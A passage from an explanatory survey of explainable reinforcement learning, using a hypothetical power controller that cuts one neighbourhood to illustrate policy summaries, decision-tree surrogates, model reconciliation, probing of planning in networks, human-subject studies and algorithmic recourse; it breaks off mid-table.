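A later variant, which *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses as its baseline, subtracts the second-best value from the best, so absurd actions no longer inflate the score. But in the two-neighbourhood example, cutting A and cutting B tie for best. The hot afternoon therefore scores 0, and the summary would leave out the one decision that the residents of B want to see.

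High-scoring states can also be ones where nobody would need guidance. In a small Pac-Man task, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the original score favoured positions right next to the food. And because the score uses the system's own action values, a badly trained system may give a dangerous state a low score if those values don't reflect the danger.

Separate summaries of several agents can also mislead when read together. Suppose two repair crews each go to A first on 60 percent of days, but they go there together on only 20 percent of days and split up on the other 80. Each crew's summary will show it going to A first, so the two summaries together describe an unusual day. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns of this effect in summaries that show each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side.

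Viewers of clips also have to work out the pattern in the agent's behavior themselves. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to do this. Their program turned 50 recorded episodes in a grid world into sentences about what the agent observed and did, and the model summarized them. Six graduate students in reinforcement learning checked the results. On average, the summaries covered about 81 percent of the points the students had made themselves, and the students confirmed about 82 percent of the points in the summaries, with partial matches counting as half. All six rejected a claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls".

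In a separate study with 192 participants, about three quarters preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS clips, but the text did not make them significantly better at recognising which agent it described. Some participants liked that the text explained why the agent made odd turns. The language model had seen only observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was a guess from behaviour. A written summary could still be very useful to the residents of B, because "it always cuts B" is a pattern in the logs.

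### Readable policies

If a policy is simple enough, people can read it instead of watching samples of it. Saulières describes policies in the form of decision trees, lists of rules, graphs, equations and short programs. A decision tree asks a series of questions about the current state and ends in a leaf, which names an action. A tree for the power controller might have three leaves:

- If supply covers demand, cut nobody.
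- Otherwise, if the surge probability is below 0.2, drain the battery.
- Otherwise, cut B.

The residents can see immediately from the tree that the controller never cuts A, but not why the threshold is 0.2, because the tree contains the decisions but not the costs they are based on.

Developers can train a readable policy directly, or they can train a neural network and then fit a surrogate policy, a simpler policy that imitates it. The simplest way to fit a surrogate is to train a tree on recordings of the network's states and actions, but this often fails because the recordings cover only the states that the network visits. The power controller never drains the battery on a hot afternoon, so its recordings don't include the next morning with an empty battery. If the tree drains the battery once by mistake, it has no examples of the resulting state and must guess its next action, which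 may take it even further from the recorded states. A tree that matches the network's action 99 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of differing from it at least once in 100 steps.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER, which trains the tree on states that the tree itself reaches. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, sets out the loop:

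1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the collection, choosing states more often if the wrong action would be costly.
5. Train a new tree on that set and go back to the first step.
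6. After the last round, keep the tree that performed best.

The weight in the fourth step is $V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a)$, computed from the network's values. If the network always takes its highest-valued action, this equals the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS, so the hot afternoon again gets a weight of 2. The weights help a small tree use its few leaves where mistakes lose the most value. VIPER builds on an earlier imitation method, DAgger, whose theoretical guarantees require a kind of learning algorithm that does not exist for decision trees, so Bastani and colleagues use a heuristic.

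A tree that earns as much reward as the network may still misrepresent it. If a surrogate for the power controller cut A every time instead of B, it would earn the same reward, but the residents of B would get a false account of why their lights were out. Operators can avoid this by running the plant with the tree instead of the network. The tree then describes the decisions accurately because it makes them, though the plant may perform worse.

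Running the tree also allows software to check it exhaustively. In a toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues replaced a network of 600 neurons with a tree of 31 nodes, then used an automatic theorem prover to check whether the tree would ever let the ball leave the arena. The check took under five seconds and found a failure when the ball started on the right. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed it.

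Bastani and colleagues reported that their trees matched the original networks on three simple tasks. Later researchers found larger losses on harder ones. *DiPRL* (2026) includes tests of VIPER, and Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, used a related method with up to 1,024 leaves per tree:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Source |
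|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 0.97 | 0.55 | DiPRL |
| Land a spacecraft | 283 | 164 | DiPRL |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Run on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walk on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 | Ringer and Tokic |

Even the pole-balancing result depends on the version of the task. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) points out that VIPER's original perfect score came from an easier version with 200 steps instead of 500, and cites a later average of only 367 on the 500-step version. DiPRL, however, found that VIPER matched the network on the 500-step version. Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, are also difficult for ordinary trees because each leaf outputs one fixed value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware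 Policy Distillation* (2026) recommends testing how such a tree changes the machine's physical behaviour as well as its reward.

Training a readable policy directly removes the gap between the surrogate and the original, but it is harder because a program either takes a branch or doesn't, which doesn't suit the small adjustments through which neural networks learn. One earlier method trains a smooth mixture of possible programs and then keeps a single program. In DiPRL's tests, the earlier method's mixture scored 0.63 on the door task but its final program scored only 0.32, because reducing the mixture to one program removed useful branches. DiPRL instead reduces the mixing gradually during training.

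The size of a readable policy depends on how regular its decisions are. A table with one row per state doubles in size with each added yes-or-no feature, while a decision tree can cover many states with one leaf. But trees for realistic tasks quickly become unreadable. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), a tree with at most 15 questions before each action has about 1,800 questions in total for each agent, and one with at most 20 has about 4,200. A person could follow any single path through such a tree without understanding the policy as a whole.

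Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, so practical algorithms build trees one question at a time and accept that they may be larger than necessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. Ringer and Tokic instead prune trees after they are built. Their main method removes the branches the policy uses least, reruns the policy and restores a branch if the reward falls too far. On one spacecraft task, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90 percent of the network's score, one with 121 leaves earned 52 percent, and one with 32 leaves earned 78 percent. Scores varied a lot between runs, so some of these differences are noise. The method could also remove a branch that handles a rare emergency, which an auditor would particularly want to read, if no such emergency occurs in the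 test runs.

Ringer and Tokic measure a decision tree's readability by counting its leaves, but acknowledge that a larger tree with familiar questions may be easier to understand than a smaller one. Nobody has yet found a measure of size that reliably predicts whether people understand a policy.

### Why a step is in the plan

Planning researchers have long used causal links to show how one action prepares for another, which neither clips nor trees do. A causal link connects a step that produces a condition to a later step that needs it. Baier and colleagues describe such links as a common way to justify what an individual action contributes to a plan.

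Suppose the controller plans to charge the battery in the morning, cut power to B in the afternoon and discharge the battery in the evening. A causal link runs from the first step to the third, because charging fills the battery and the evening step needs it full. Draining the battery in the afternoon would break the link. The cut protects the link by reducing demand to what the plant can generate. B's residents could therefore learn that they lost power so that the battery would still be full at six.

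Causal links take little computation, since a planner needs about one for each condition that each step depends on. Reading them takes more effort, because even a simple plan may have hundreds or thousands of steps, as Baier and colleagues note. Links also show only that a step helps the plan succeed, and cutting A would have protected the battery equally well. On seven evenings in ten no surge comes, so the step used to justify the cut is unnecessary.

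### Correcting the user's model

People may also reject a plan because they believe something different about the world. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an explanation should reconcile the two models. The system looks for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that would make its plan optimal there too. If $M_U$ is the user's model, $M_S$ is the system's and $\pi$ is the plan, it solves

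$$\min_{E}\ |E| \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ is optimal in } M_U+E$$

where $E$ contains only corrections that bring $M_U$ closer to $M_S$.

Suppose the residents think that the surge probability is 0.1 and that a cut costs a neighbourhood 5. The controller uses 0.3 and 4. In the residents' model, draining the battery is clearly better. The system can test each correction:

| Correction to the residents' model | Cost of cutting | Cost of draining | Best action |
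|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | Drain |
| A cut costs 4 | 4 | 2 | Drain |
| The surge probability is 0.3 | 5 | 6 | Cut |

The smallest sufficient explanation is that the surge probability is 0.3. The residents would still disagree with the controller about the cost of a power cut, but that makes no difference today. On another afternoon, with a surge probability of 0.22, draining the battery would cost 4.4. The controller would cut power, but the residents would again expect it to drain the battery, so they would need a second explanation.

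With $n$ differences between the models there are $2^n$ possible sets of corrections, or about a million for 20 differences. The system may have to solve a new planning problem for each set it tests, and the time needed to solve each problem can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The system also needs information about what the user believes. The Dagstuhl participants listed learning a user's model as an open problem, along with detecting when the user and the system describe the task in different terms. Baier and colleagues add that very little work has applied model reconciliation to reinforcement learning.

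Model reconciliation also assumes that the system is right. If the true surge probability is 0.1, the explanation replaces the residents' correct belief with the operator's mistaken one. Baier and Kaisers criticise this one-way approach and argue that explanations should also let users correct the system. Reconciliation also cannot help with the question "Why us and not A?", because cutting A and cutting B are both optimal in the controller's own model.

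### Explaining a search

Some systems do not compute a full policy in advance. A chess program such as AlphaZero searches from the current position each time it has to move. It builds a tree of possible futures, estimates how good they are and makes one move. This search tree records the futures the program explored, whereas a decision tree is a rule for choosing actions.

For the power controller, the search tree is small enough to print, so anyone can check the reasoning. But the number of branches multiplies with each step. With 30 possible moves per turn, looking six moves ahead gives 729 million sequences. The twenty-neighbourhood plant has about two million possible actions at each step, so two steps give about four trillion sequences.

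Search programs explore only the branches that look promising, which makes their choices harder to explain. A chess student may ask why the program didn't capture the queen. As Baier and Kaisers point out, the program may never have examined that capture, because it predicted that the exchange would go badly. It could run a new search on the capture and report the result, which may be informative but wouldn't show why it chose its original move. The new search may even find that the capture was better.

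A neural network often scores the positions where the search stops, so an explanation that ends with "the network rated this position highly" leaves the rating unexplained. Baier and Kaisers suggest drawing attention to moves that the network first rated badly and the search then found to be best, or the reverse. This would show the student where the search changed the assessment of a move. Researchers still have no general method for choosing the few branches, out of thousands, that a particular user needs to see.

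### Planning inside trained networks

A network trained by reinforcement learning usually outputs an action without running an explicit search, but recent work shows that some of these networks represent future steps. Baier and Kaisers, however, cite the view that such systems do not need to reason about the future and that the reasons for their actions get lost during training.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity where the player would walk and which way it would push each box. The probes could recover the planned routes before the player moved. To test whether the network used this information,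 the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, and the player's behaviour changed to match.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports something similar in a language model. When the model wrote rhyming verse, it represented candidate rhyme words before it began the line. Suppressing one of those words made it write a line with a different ending.

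These methods can reveal what actions a network is planning, which a surrogate tree or a log of past actions may not. They don't by themselves show why the network selects one plan over another. A researcher also has to think of each concept to test and collect labelled examples for its probe, so the work grows with the number of concepts. A probe for "surge this evening" might show that the power controller predicts surges, but it will miss any other quantity the controller relies on that nobody has thought to test.

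### When to explain, and how to explain a change of plan

All these methods leave open when a system should offer an explanation. Explaining every action would overwhelm people, and waiting for questions assumes that they know something has happened. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar, whose discussion Baier and colleagues report, considered several triggers. The power example shows how easily they can miss the people affected:

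- A system could explain risky choices, whose outcomes vary widely in value. Draining the battery would qualify, since it leads to a loss of 0 or 20. Cutting B would not, because its outcome is certain.
- It could explain unexpected outcomes, such as a sudden fall in the value of the state. A surge on an empty battery would qualify. A cut costs exactly what the controller expected.
- It could explain departures from its past behaviour. The eleventh cut to B is not a departure.
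- It could explain choices between nearly equal options. This is the only one of the four that would alert the residents of B, and the working group warned that people may not accept an explanation when the system has broken the tie arbitrarily.

The group also suggested learning triggers from data, such as the moments when human drivers take over from an automated car. They doubted that a system could reliably detect when its behaviour surprises someone, because it would need a detailed model of what that person expected.

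Changes of plan are even harder to explain. Suppose that at noon the controller forecasts a surge probability of 0.15 and tells the residents that it will drain the battery, at an expected cost of 3. At three o'clock the forecast rises to 0.3, and the controller cuts B instead. Model reconciliation would work well here if the noon model replaced the user's model, because the new forecast is the single correction that makes the new plan optimal.

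A plan may also change even if the world has not changed. Many search programs sample possible futures at random, so a second search from the same position can recommend a different action, as can a search given more computing time. In these cases the two models are identical, so there is no correction to report. An accurate explanation would have to describe the search itself, perhaps by stating that the two options were too close for the search to separate.

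Retraining changes the policy as a whole. Clips of situations in which the old and new versions disagree, as in *I Don't Think So*, can show people what changed. In a study of this problem reported in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an agent in a grid world and then judged demonstrations of its updated policy. The Dagstuhl participants called for a general framework covering changes of plan across planning and reinforcement learning, but left its design open.

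## What experiments with people have found

An explanation can match the controller's computation exactly and still be useless to the residents of B, because they misread it or because it doesn't help with their decision. Testing whether an explanation is useful requires experiments with people. In some early experiments, which used strategy games, Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and decomposed rewards, and Madumal and colleagues asked people to predict an agent's next action. In later experiments, people have worked out an agent's goal, looked for the cause of a failure, cooked soup with an agent and prescribed drugs after seeing an agent's advice.

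### What an experiment can measure

Asking people whether an explanation was clear gives a self-reported measure. Checking whether they can do something with it gives an objective one. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call for more objective measures and compare several. For the power controller, such tests might look like this:

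| Test | Example question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Which neighbourhood will lose power today? | People may guess correctly without the explanation |
| Identify the goal | Is the controller saving charge for the evening or protecting the battery from wear? | Researchers have to train several agents with different rewards |
| Find a fault | What about this afternoon made the controller choose badly? | The explanation may give the answer away |
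| Make a joint decision | Do operators who see explanations prevent more losses? | Operators may do well while ignoring the explanations |

It is easy to test whether people can predict the next action, but they can succeed for the wrong reason. A resident who has seen B lose power ten times will predict the eleventh cut without any help, and could predict every cut yet be wrong about its purpose. In an experiment in *ReShap* (2026), 50 people looked at screens from the game Ms. Pacman beside a decision tree and worked out which action the tree would choose. This measures whether people can follow a tree, not whether they can anticipate the agent without one.

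Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how far people get by guessing. They also suggest recording how long people take to answer, though they warn that this measure is very noisy.

For an operator, the most important test is the last one in the table, whether people's decisions improve. Moll and Dorsch (2025) reviewed work from 2017 to 2025 in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* and found that researchers rarely measure this.

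### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Energy pills let the player eat the ghosts for a short time. Each agent had a different reward:

- 1 for each dot eaten;
- 1 for each energy pill or ghost eaten;
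- 0.5 for each time step survived;
- −0.5 for each time step survived, which teaches the agent to lose a life quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each of four types of explanation. Each question showed a moment in the game and an explanation of what one agent did there, and the participant had to choose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Someone who guessed would be right 25 percent of the time.

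One type of explanation was a video clip of the agent acting in a similar situation during its training. Another showed, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expected in each of the next 40 time steps. The other two covered only the next action, one with a sentence describing it and the other with a saliency map of the screen. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end of each set, how well the explanation had helped them understand the goal.

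| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video clip | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video clips beat guessing for all four goals. With the clips, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right, compared with nine with the reward forecast, eight with the sentence and five with the saliency map. Guessing would produce about five.

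Some of the averages combine very different scores for different goals. With the reward forecast, participants were right 50.5 percent of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, and only about 30 percent of the time about the rest. That agent was the only one that expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs. With the sentence, participants were right 46.5 percent of the time about the agent that was trying to survive. But they chose "survive" for 36 percent of all the sentence questions, so they would have got about 36 percent right for that agent even if they had ignored the sentences.

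The saliency maps consistently misled people about the agents' goals, and the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. When the agent was trying to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers were that it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those the network relies on. Atrey and colleagues had criticised researchers for inferring purposes from bright regions, and members of the public seem to make the same inference.

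Even with the clips, people often misidentified an agent's goal. 69.3 percent were right about the agent that ate pills and ghosts, but only 40.5 percent were right about the one that ate dots. Slightly more people thought that agent was after pills and ghosts. Clips work less well when two goals lead to similar behaviour, which is when an operator would most need help.

The study had no group without explanations, but the sentence comes close to a baseline, since Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action could serve as one. The clip added about 24 percentage points over the sentence. The most useful explanation was therefore a recording of what the agent does, with no information about how it computes its actions. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey confusing, that there were no attention checks after the start, and that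 the agents sometimes played poorly relative to their own goals.

### Why liking an explanation is weak evidence

Participants in the Ms. Pacman study felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video clip, but they answered correctly about half as often with the sentence. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but it came second in accuracy. Their ratings of understanding and of how easy the goal was to identify did not correlate with their number of correct answers.

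More confident answers were usually more accurate for the clips, but tended to be slightly less accurate for the sentence. The 48 answers about the sentence given with the highest confidence were right only 20.8 percent of the time. Towers and colleagues describe the same mismatch in two earlier studies. People chose the better of two agents in the study by Septon and colleagues, and picked the sources of reward that mattered most to an agent in the one by Huber and colleagues.

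A likely reason is that people can judge whether a sentence is easy to read but can't compare it with the policy. "The agent moves left" is clear, and a reader can think of a goal that fits it. The participants who preferred MeanRESP's explanations of a simulated car couldn't compare them with the policy either.

Gyevnar and Towers point out that self-reports help predict whether people will adopt an explanation tool, and that researchers can compare them with performance to detect overconfidence. An explanation that people like but misunderstand may be worse than none, because it gives them false beliefs that they hold firmly. Self-reports depend on how researchers word the questions and whom they ask, so they are hard to compare across studies.

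### Finding the cause of a failure

Explanations did much better in an experiment by Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second model that works in reverse. It takes the action a user wanted and the state that action would lead to, and generates a picture of what the world should have looked like beforehand for the agent to choose that action. For the power controller, this might be a picture of the same hot afternoon with a much lower forecast for the evening.

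The researchers' agents made coffee in a simple game world. The recipes were odd, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The researchers deliberately trained the agents in surroundings that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object and recorded how the agents went wrong.

All 70 participants watched the recordings and saw four snapshots from each. A randomly chosen 37 also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent expected. To identify the cause, participants had to pick the right object from four options and the right description of what had happened to it from another four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

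| Change to the surroundings | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked access to an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

Both groups took about three and a half minutes per recording. The group with the pictures also reported a lower workload, more satisfaction and more trust. In this study, people liked the explanations that helped them, but the researchers know the explanations helped only because they also measured accuracy.

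The result is strong partly because the explanation closely matched the question. Someone who sees a stove in the expected picture and none in the snapshot has nearly found the answer. Gyevnar and Towers warn that counterfactual explanations often contain the answer to a counterfactual test. An explanation should give the answer to a person who has to put the stove back, but the result doesn't show that participants understood the policy well enough to predict what it would do in a different kitchen.

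The experiment was also easier than most real investigations. Each failure had one cause, always a change in the surroundings, and the researchers had already found the moment when the agent went off course. The residents of B would have to find that moment in months of records, and no picture of the afternoon would reveal the tie-breaking rule behind their problem. Singh and colleagues hope people could use the pictures to change an agent's surroundings and so control it, but they did not test this.

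The increase in trust is harder to interpret. Every recording showed a failure, so it would be a mistake for people to rely on the agent more afterward, but it might be reasonable for them to trust the generated pictures more.

### Explanations while a system is acting

Participants in both of those experiments could study the explanations at leisure, whereas passengers in an automated car have a few seconds. In *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning*, Goldman, Bustin and colleagues (2025) generated notifications from a planner's own reasoning and tested them on 800 people in simulated drives. The notifications gave the next planned step, a contrast with an alternative or information about the value of a choice, and were displayed on three different schedules.

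People who received notifications reported significantly less misunderstanding than those who saw only an ordinary moving display. Understanding also rose significantly among participants who had used driver-assistance systems before, and among first-time users who did not distrust the systems at the start. Trust rose significantly only in a narrower group, which included people over 60 who had used such systems and did not distrust them.

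The overall result comes from 800 participants, so it is less likely to be a fluke than a result from a small study. The findings for subgroups are weaker, because researchers who examine many subgroups will find some differences by chance. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the car too little before; if the car drives badly, trusting it more puts passengers in greater danger.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) measured performance as well as opinions. Its 38 participants each played four 80-second rounds of Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent make soup in a cramped kitchen. One part of the agent's policy chooses a subtask, such as picking up an onion, and another part carries it out. The explanations gave the chosen subtask, so they came directly from the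 computation that controlled the agent.

In a pilot, a constant stream of announcements overwhelmed people, so the researchers limited announcements to useful moments, such as when the human was in the agent's way, and spaced them at least six seconds apart. In the main experiment, 14 people played without explanations, 14 saw them as text and 10 heard them spoken.

Players without explanations scored 125 on average and players with them scored 114, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fernandes and Sardinha emphasise that players with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per round compared with 4.6, but this difference was not significant either. Judging by these averages, the explanation groups started about 18 points behind and were still about 4 points behind in the last round. Their faster improvement may be due to the explanations or to their lower starting scores,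 which left more room to improve.

People who heard the announcements rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.3 for people who read them and 4.7 for people who played with a silent agent. This effect was significant even after a correction for multiple tests. Fernandes and Sardinha think it arose because the agent chooses its subtask afresh at every time step, so it may announce that it is fetching a plate and then fetch an onion. One participant who read the text said that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another. Several players didn't notice the text, but the voice was hard to miss.

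If this is right, an announcement can accurately reflect the system's computation when it appears and still mislead people, because they take it as a promise. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the study was too small to reliably detect anything but large differences.

### Doctors and dosing advice

Some of the best evidence about experts comes from treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors give patients fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, recommends doses.

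Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both drugs for 16 patients described on a computer. The doctors got no advice for some patients. For others, they saw the doses that other doctors had chosen, the system's doses alone, or the system's doses with a list of the patient features that had influenced it most.

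The system's advice shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres per hour from what doctors prescribed without advice. When an explanation was added, the shift was about the same, at 85 millilitres per hour. For vasopressors, the shift was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The explanation may have had no effect because the doctors who were open to the advice already followed it without one. Some doctors also commented that the features listed in the explanation didn't make physiological sense.

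Doctors' opinions of the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. A similar mismatch between ratings and behaviour appeared in the Ms. Pacman research. Because no correct dose was available, the researchers could measure only how much the system influenced the doctors, not whether they prescribed well. They also cite an experiment outside medicine in which both good and poor explanations made people follow a system's advice more closely. An explanation that works like this only reassures people, which would be dangerous when the advice is wrong.

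The same research group later tested doctors with bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a working monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor treated six patients. The researchers invented the system's recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with extremely high or low doses. A screen displayed each recommendation with four explanations:

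- how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives;
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying;
- the five most important patient features;
- the three most influential training cases.

The doctors said they would stop the system from automatically giving the recommended doses in 83 percent of the unsafe cases and 29 percent of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92 percent for unsafe advice also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. When the nurse argued for the unsafe advice, two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how often doctors would stop unsafe advice, because the unsafe doses were so extreme.

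Since every doctor saw all four explanations, the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped them reject bad advice. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, provide some indirect evidence. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted how often the doctors' eyes rested on each part of the room. The doctors looked at the system's screen about 960 times in unsafe cases and 700 times in safe ones. Almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself.

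Each explanation received 94 looks on average in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but with only 19 participants, this difference could be due to chance. This fits the idea that doctors recognised a dangerous dose from their own medical training and didn't need the explanation. A larger sample might still reveal a real difference. The doctors' ratings of the explanations again did not match their behaviour. They rated the training-case explanation by far the least useful, at 1.4 out of 4, but it drew the most attention of the four relative to its size on the screen.

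### Games, crowd workers and experts

People who play games or fill in online surveys for a few pounds may behave differently from people who run power plants. Some evidence for this comes from a Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues, which Fernandes and Sardinha describe. In that study, short status messages helped novices, a full decision tree did not, and explanations made experts perform worse. Experts may already have a good routine that the messages interrupt. Most of the Overcooked players were experienced gamers, which might be why explanations didn't raise their scores.

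Experiments on novices can therefore mislead us about whether an explanation will help experts. The evidence against relying on self-reports is more consistent, since ratings from both crowd workers and intensive-care doctors were poor guides to what they did.

Whether crowd workers are suitable test subjects also depends on who needs the explanation. The residents of B are not power engineers, and most passengers in automated cars are not roboticists, so an online sample may represent them better than a group of specialists would. Explanations meant for operators, however, need to be tested on operators.

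The tasks may be a bigger problem than the participants. In the Ms. Pacman study, people had to work out a goal that an operator would often know already, because somebody wrote the reward function. The operator's harder problem is to notice when the learned behaviour doesn't serve that goal. The medical experiments gave experts a realistic problem but didn't test sequential decisions, because each doctor made one decision per patient and never saw what the dose did. Festor and colleagues explain that further decisions would have multiplied the possible scenarios and left fewer similar cases to compare.

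None of these experiments had professionals supervise a system through a long series of linked decisions, which is the daily work of a power controller's operator.

### The proposed "xAI gym"

The explanation methods in these studies are hard to compare because each team used its own agents, tasks and questions. Nobody knows, for example, how well Singh and colleagues' generated pictures would work for explaining the Ms. Pacman agents. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed a shared evaluation suite, the "xAI gym", to make such comparisons easier. According to Baier and colleagues, the suite would include a few standard environments and agents, situations to explain, explanation algorithms, data with known correct answers, and questionnaires and other measurements. Researchers could replace any one part and keep the others fixed.

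The group also discussed cheaper ways to test explanations. Some properties, such as how fast a method runs, can be tested without people. For others, researchers might use large collections of human data or models of human users. For experiments with people, the group suggested pre-registration, a practice from psychology in which researchers publish their experimental plan in advance. This would help readers tell planned comparisons between subgroups from ones that researchers noticed afterwards. In their 2026 overview of the field, Baier and colleagues call for a unified taxonomy and do not mention the suite.

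The working group worried mainly that researchers would treat the suite as a scoreboard. They wanted it to produce a profile of each method's strengths and weaknesses, because people tend to maximise a single score. The Ms. Pacman results show how easily that could happen. The reward forecast came second largely because its minus signs let people identify one agent. A developer could probably raise its average further by printing those signs in red, without helping people understand the other three agents.

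## Counterfactual action sequences and recourse

The experiments described so far tested what people learn from an explanation. People who lose out under an automated system often care more about what would have to change for them to get a better result. Research on this question, known as recourse, is well developed for systems that decide one case at a time. In 2023, Nashed and colleagues listed applying recourse to sequential systems as an open conceptual question.

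### Reversing a single decision

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that they can act on. A loan applicant can pay off a debt but can't become younger. If $x$ is the applicant's data, $f$ is the model and $A(x)$ is the set of changes open to the applicant, the best recourse is the cheapest change that turns a refusal into an approval:

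$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that } f(x+a)=+1$$

The method covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. In experiments, a solver took less than a tenth of a second per person. The method can also list several options. In an invented example, a refused applicant could win approval by going from five credit cards to three, by cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

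If the solver finds no permitted change, the person provably has no recourse under the model. This can happen even with a simple model that anyone can read, such as one that relies on age. Ustun and colleagues therefore keep recourse separate from explanation. The easiest way to reverse a refusal may be unrelated to the main reason for it.

### Recourse over time

This definition assumes that the model stays fixed and that the person makes the whole change before the next decision. In practice, people often change a little at a time. For example, an applicant who goes from five credit cards to four is still refused despite the effort. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes research on people who follow advice gradually or only in part, and then need new advice.

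A person's circumstances may change between applications in ways the model never records. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) criticise earlier methods for treating the second application as a rerun of the first with different inputs. Their model carries some hidden conditions over to the second application and resamples the others.

Advice on how to reverse a rejection can fail when applicants compete for limited places. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives an example with four candidates for two places. The two rejected candidates follow their advice and reapply, but one is rejected again because a strong new candidate has also applied. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning to learn advice that accounts for its own effect on later applicants. *Your Recourse, My Loss* (2025) makes the related point that one person's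 recourse can worsen the outcome for others who share the same limited resource.

The residents of B have a more basic problem, because they never submitted an application. The controller decides from total demand, the battery level and the forecast, and one household that turns off its air conditioning barely changes any of these. If everyone in both neighbourhoods used less, demand might fall below what the plant can generate and nobody would lose power. But the residents of A never lose power, so they have little reason to join in.

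Giving the controller more information about individuals could backfire. Suppose it recorded who has a backup generator, as Nashed and colleagues suggested, and lowered the penalty for cutting B from 4 to 3 once enough residents had bought one. The controller would then cut B whenever the surge probability exceeded 0.15, instead of 0.2, so the residents would lose power more often after paying for generators.

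For these residents, the more useful question is what the controller should have done differently.

### The power cut in hindsight

Whether the controller's decision to cut B on a particular afternoon was worthwhile depends on what happened that evening, assuming the same things would have happened whatever the controller did.

| Evening | Probability | Cost of the cut | Cost of draining | Effect of the cut |
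|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surge | 0.7 | 4 | 0 | Wasted 4 |
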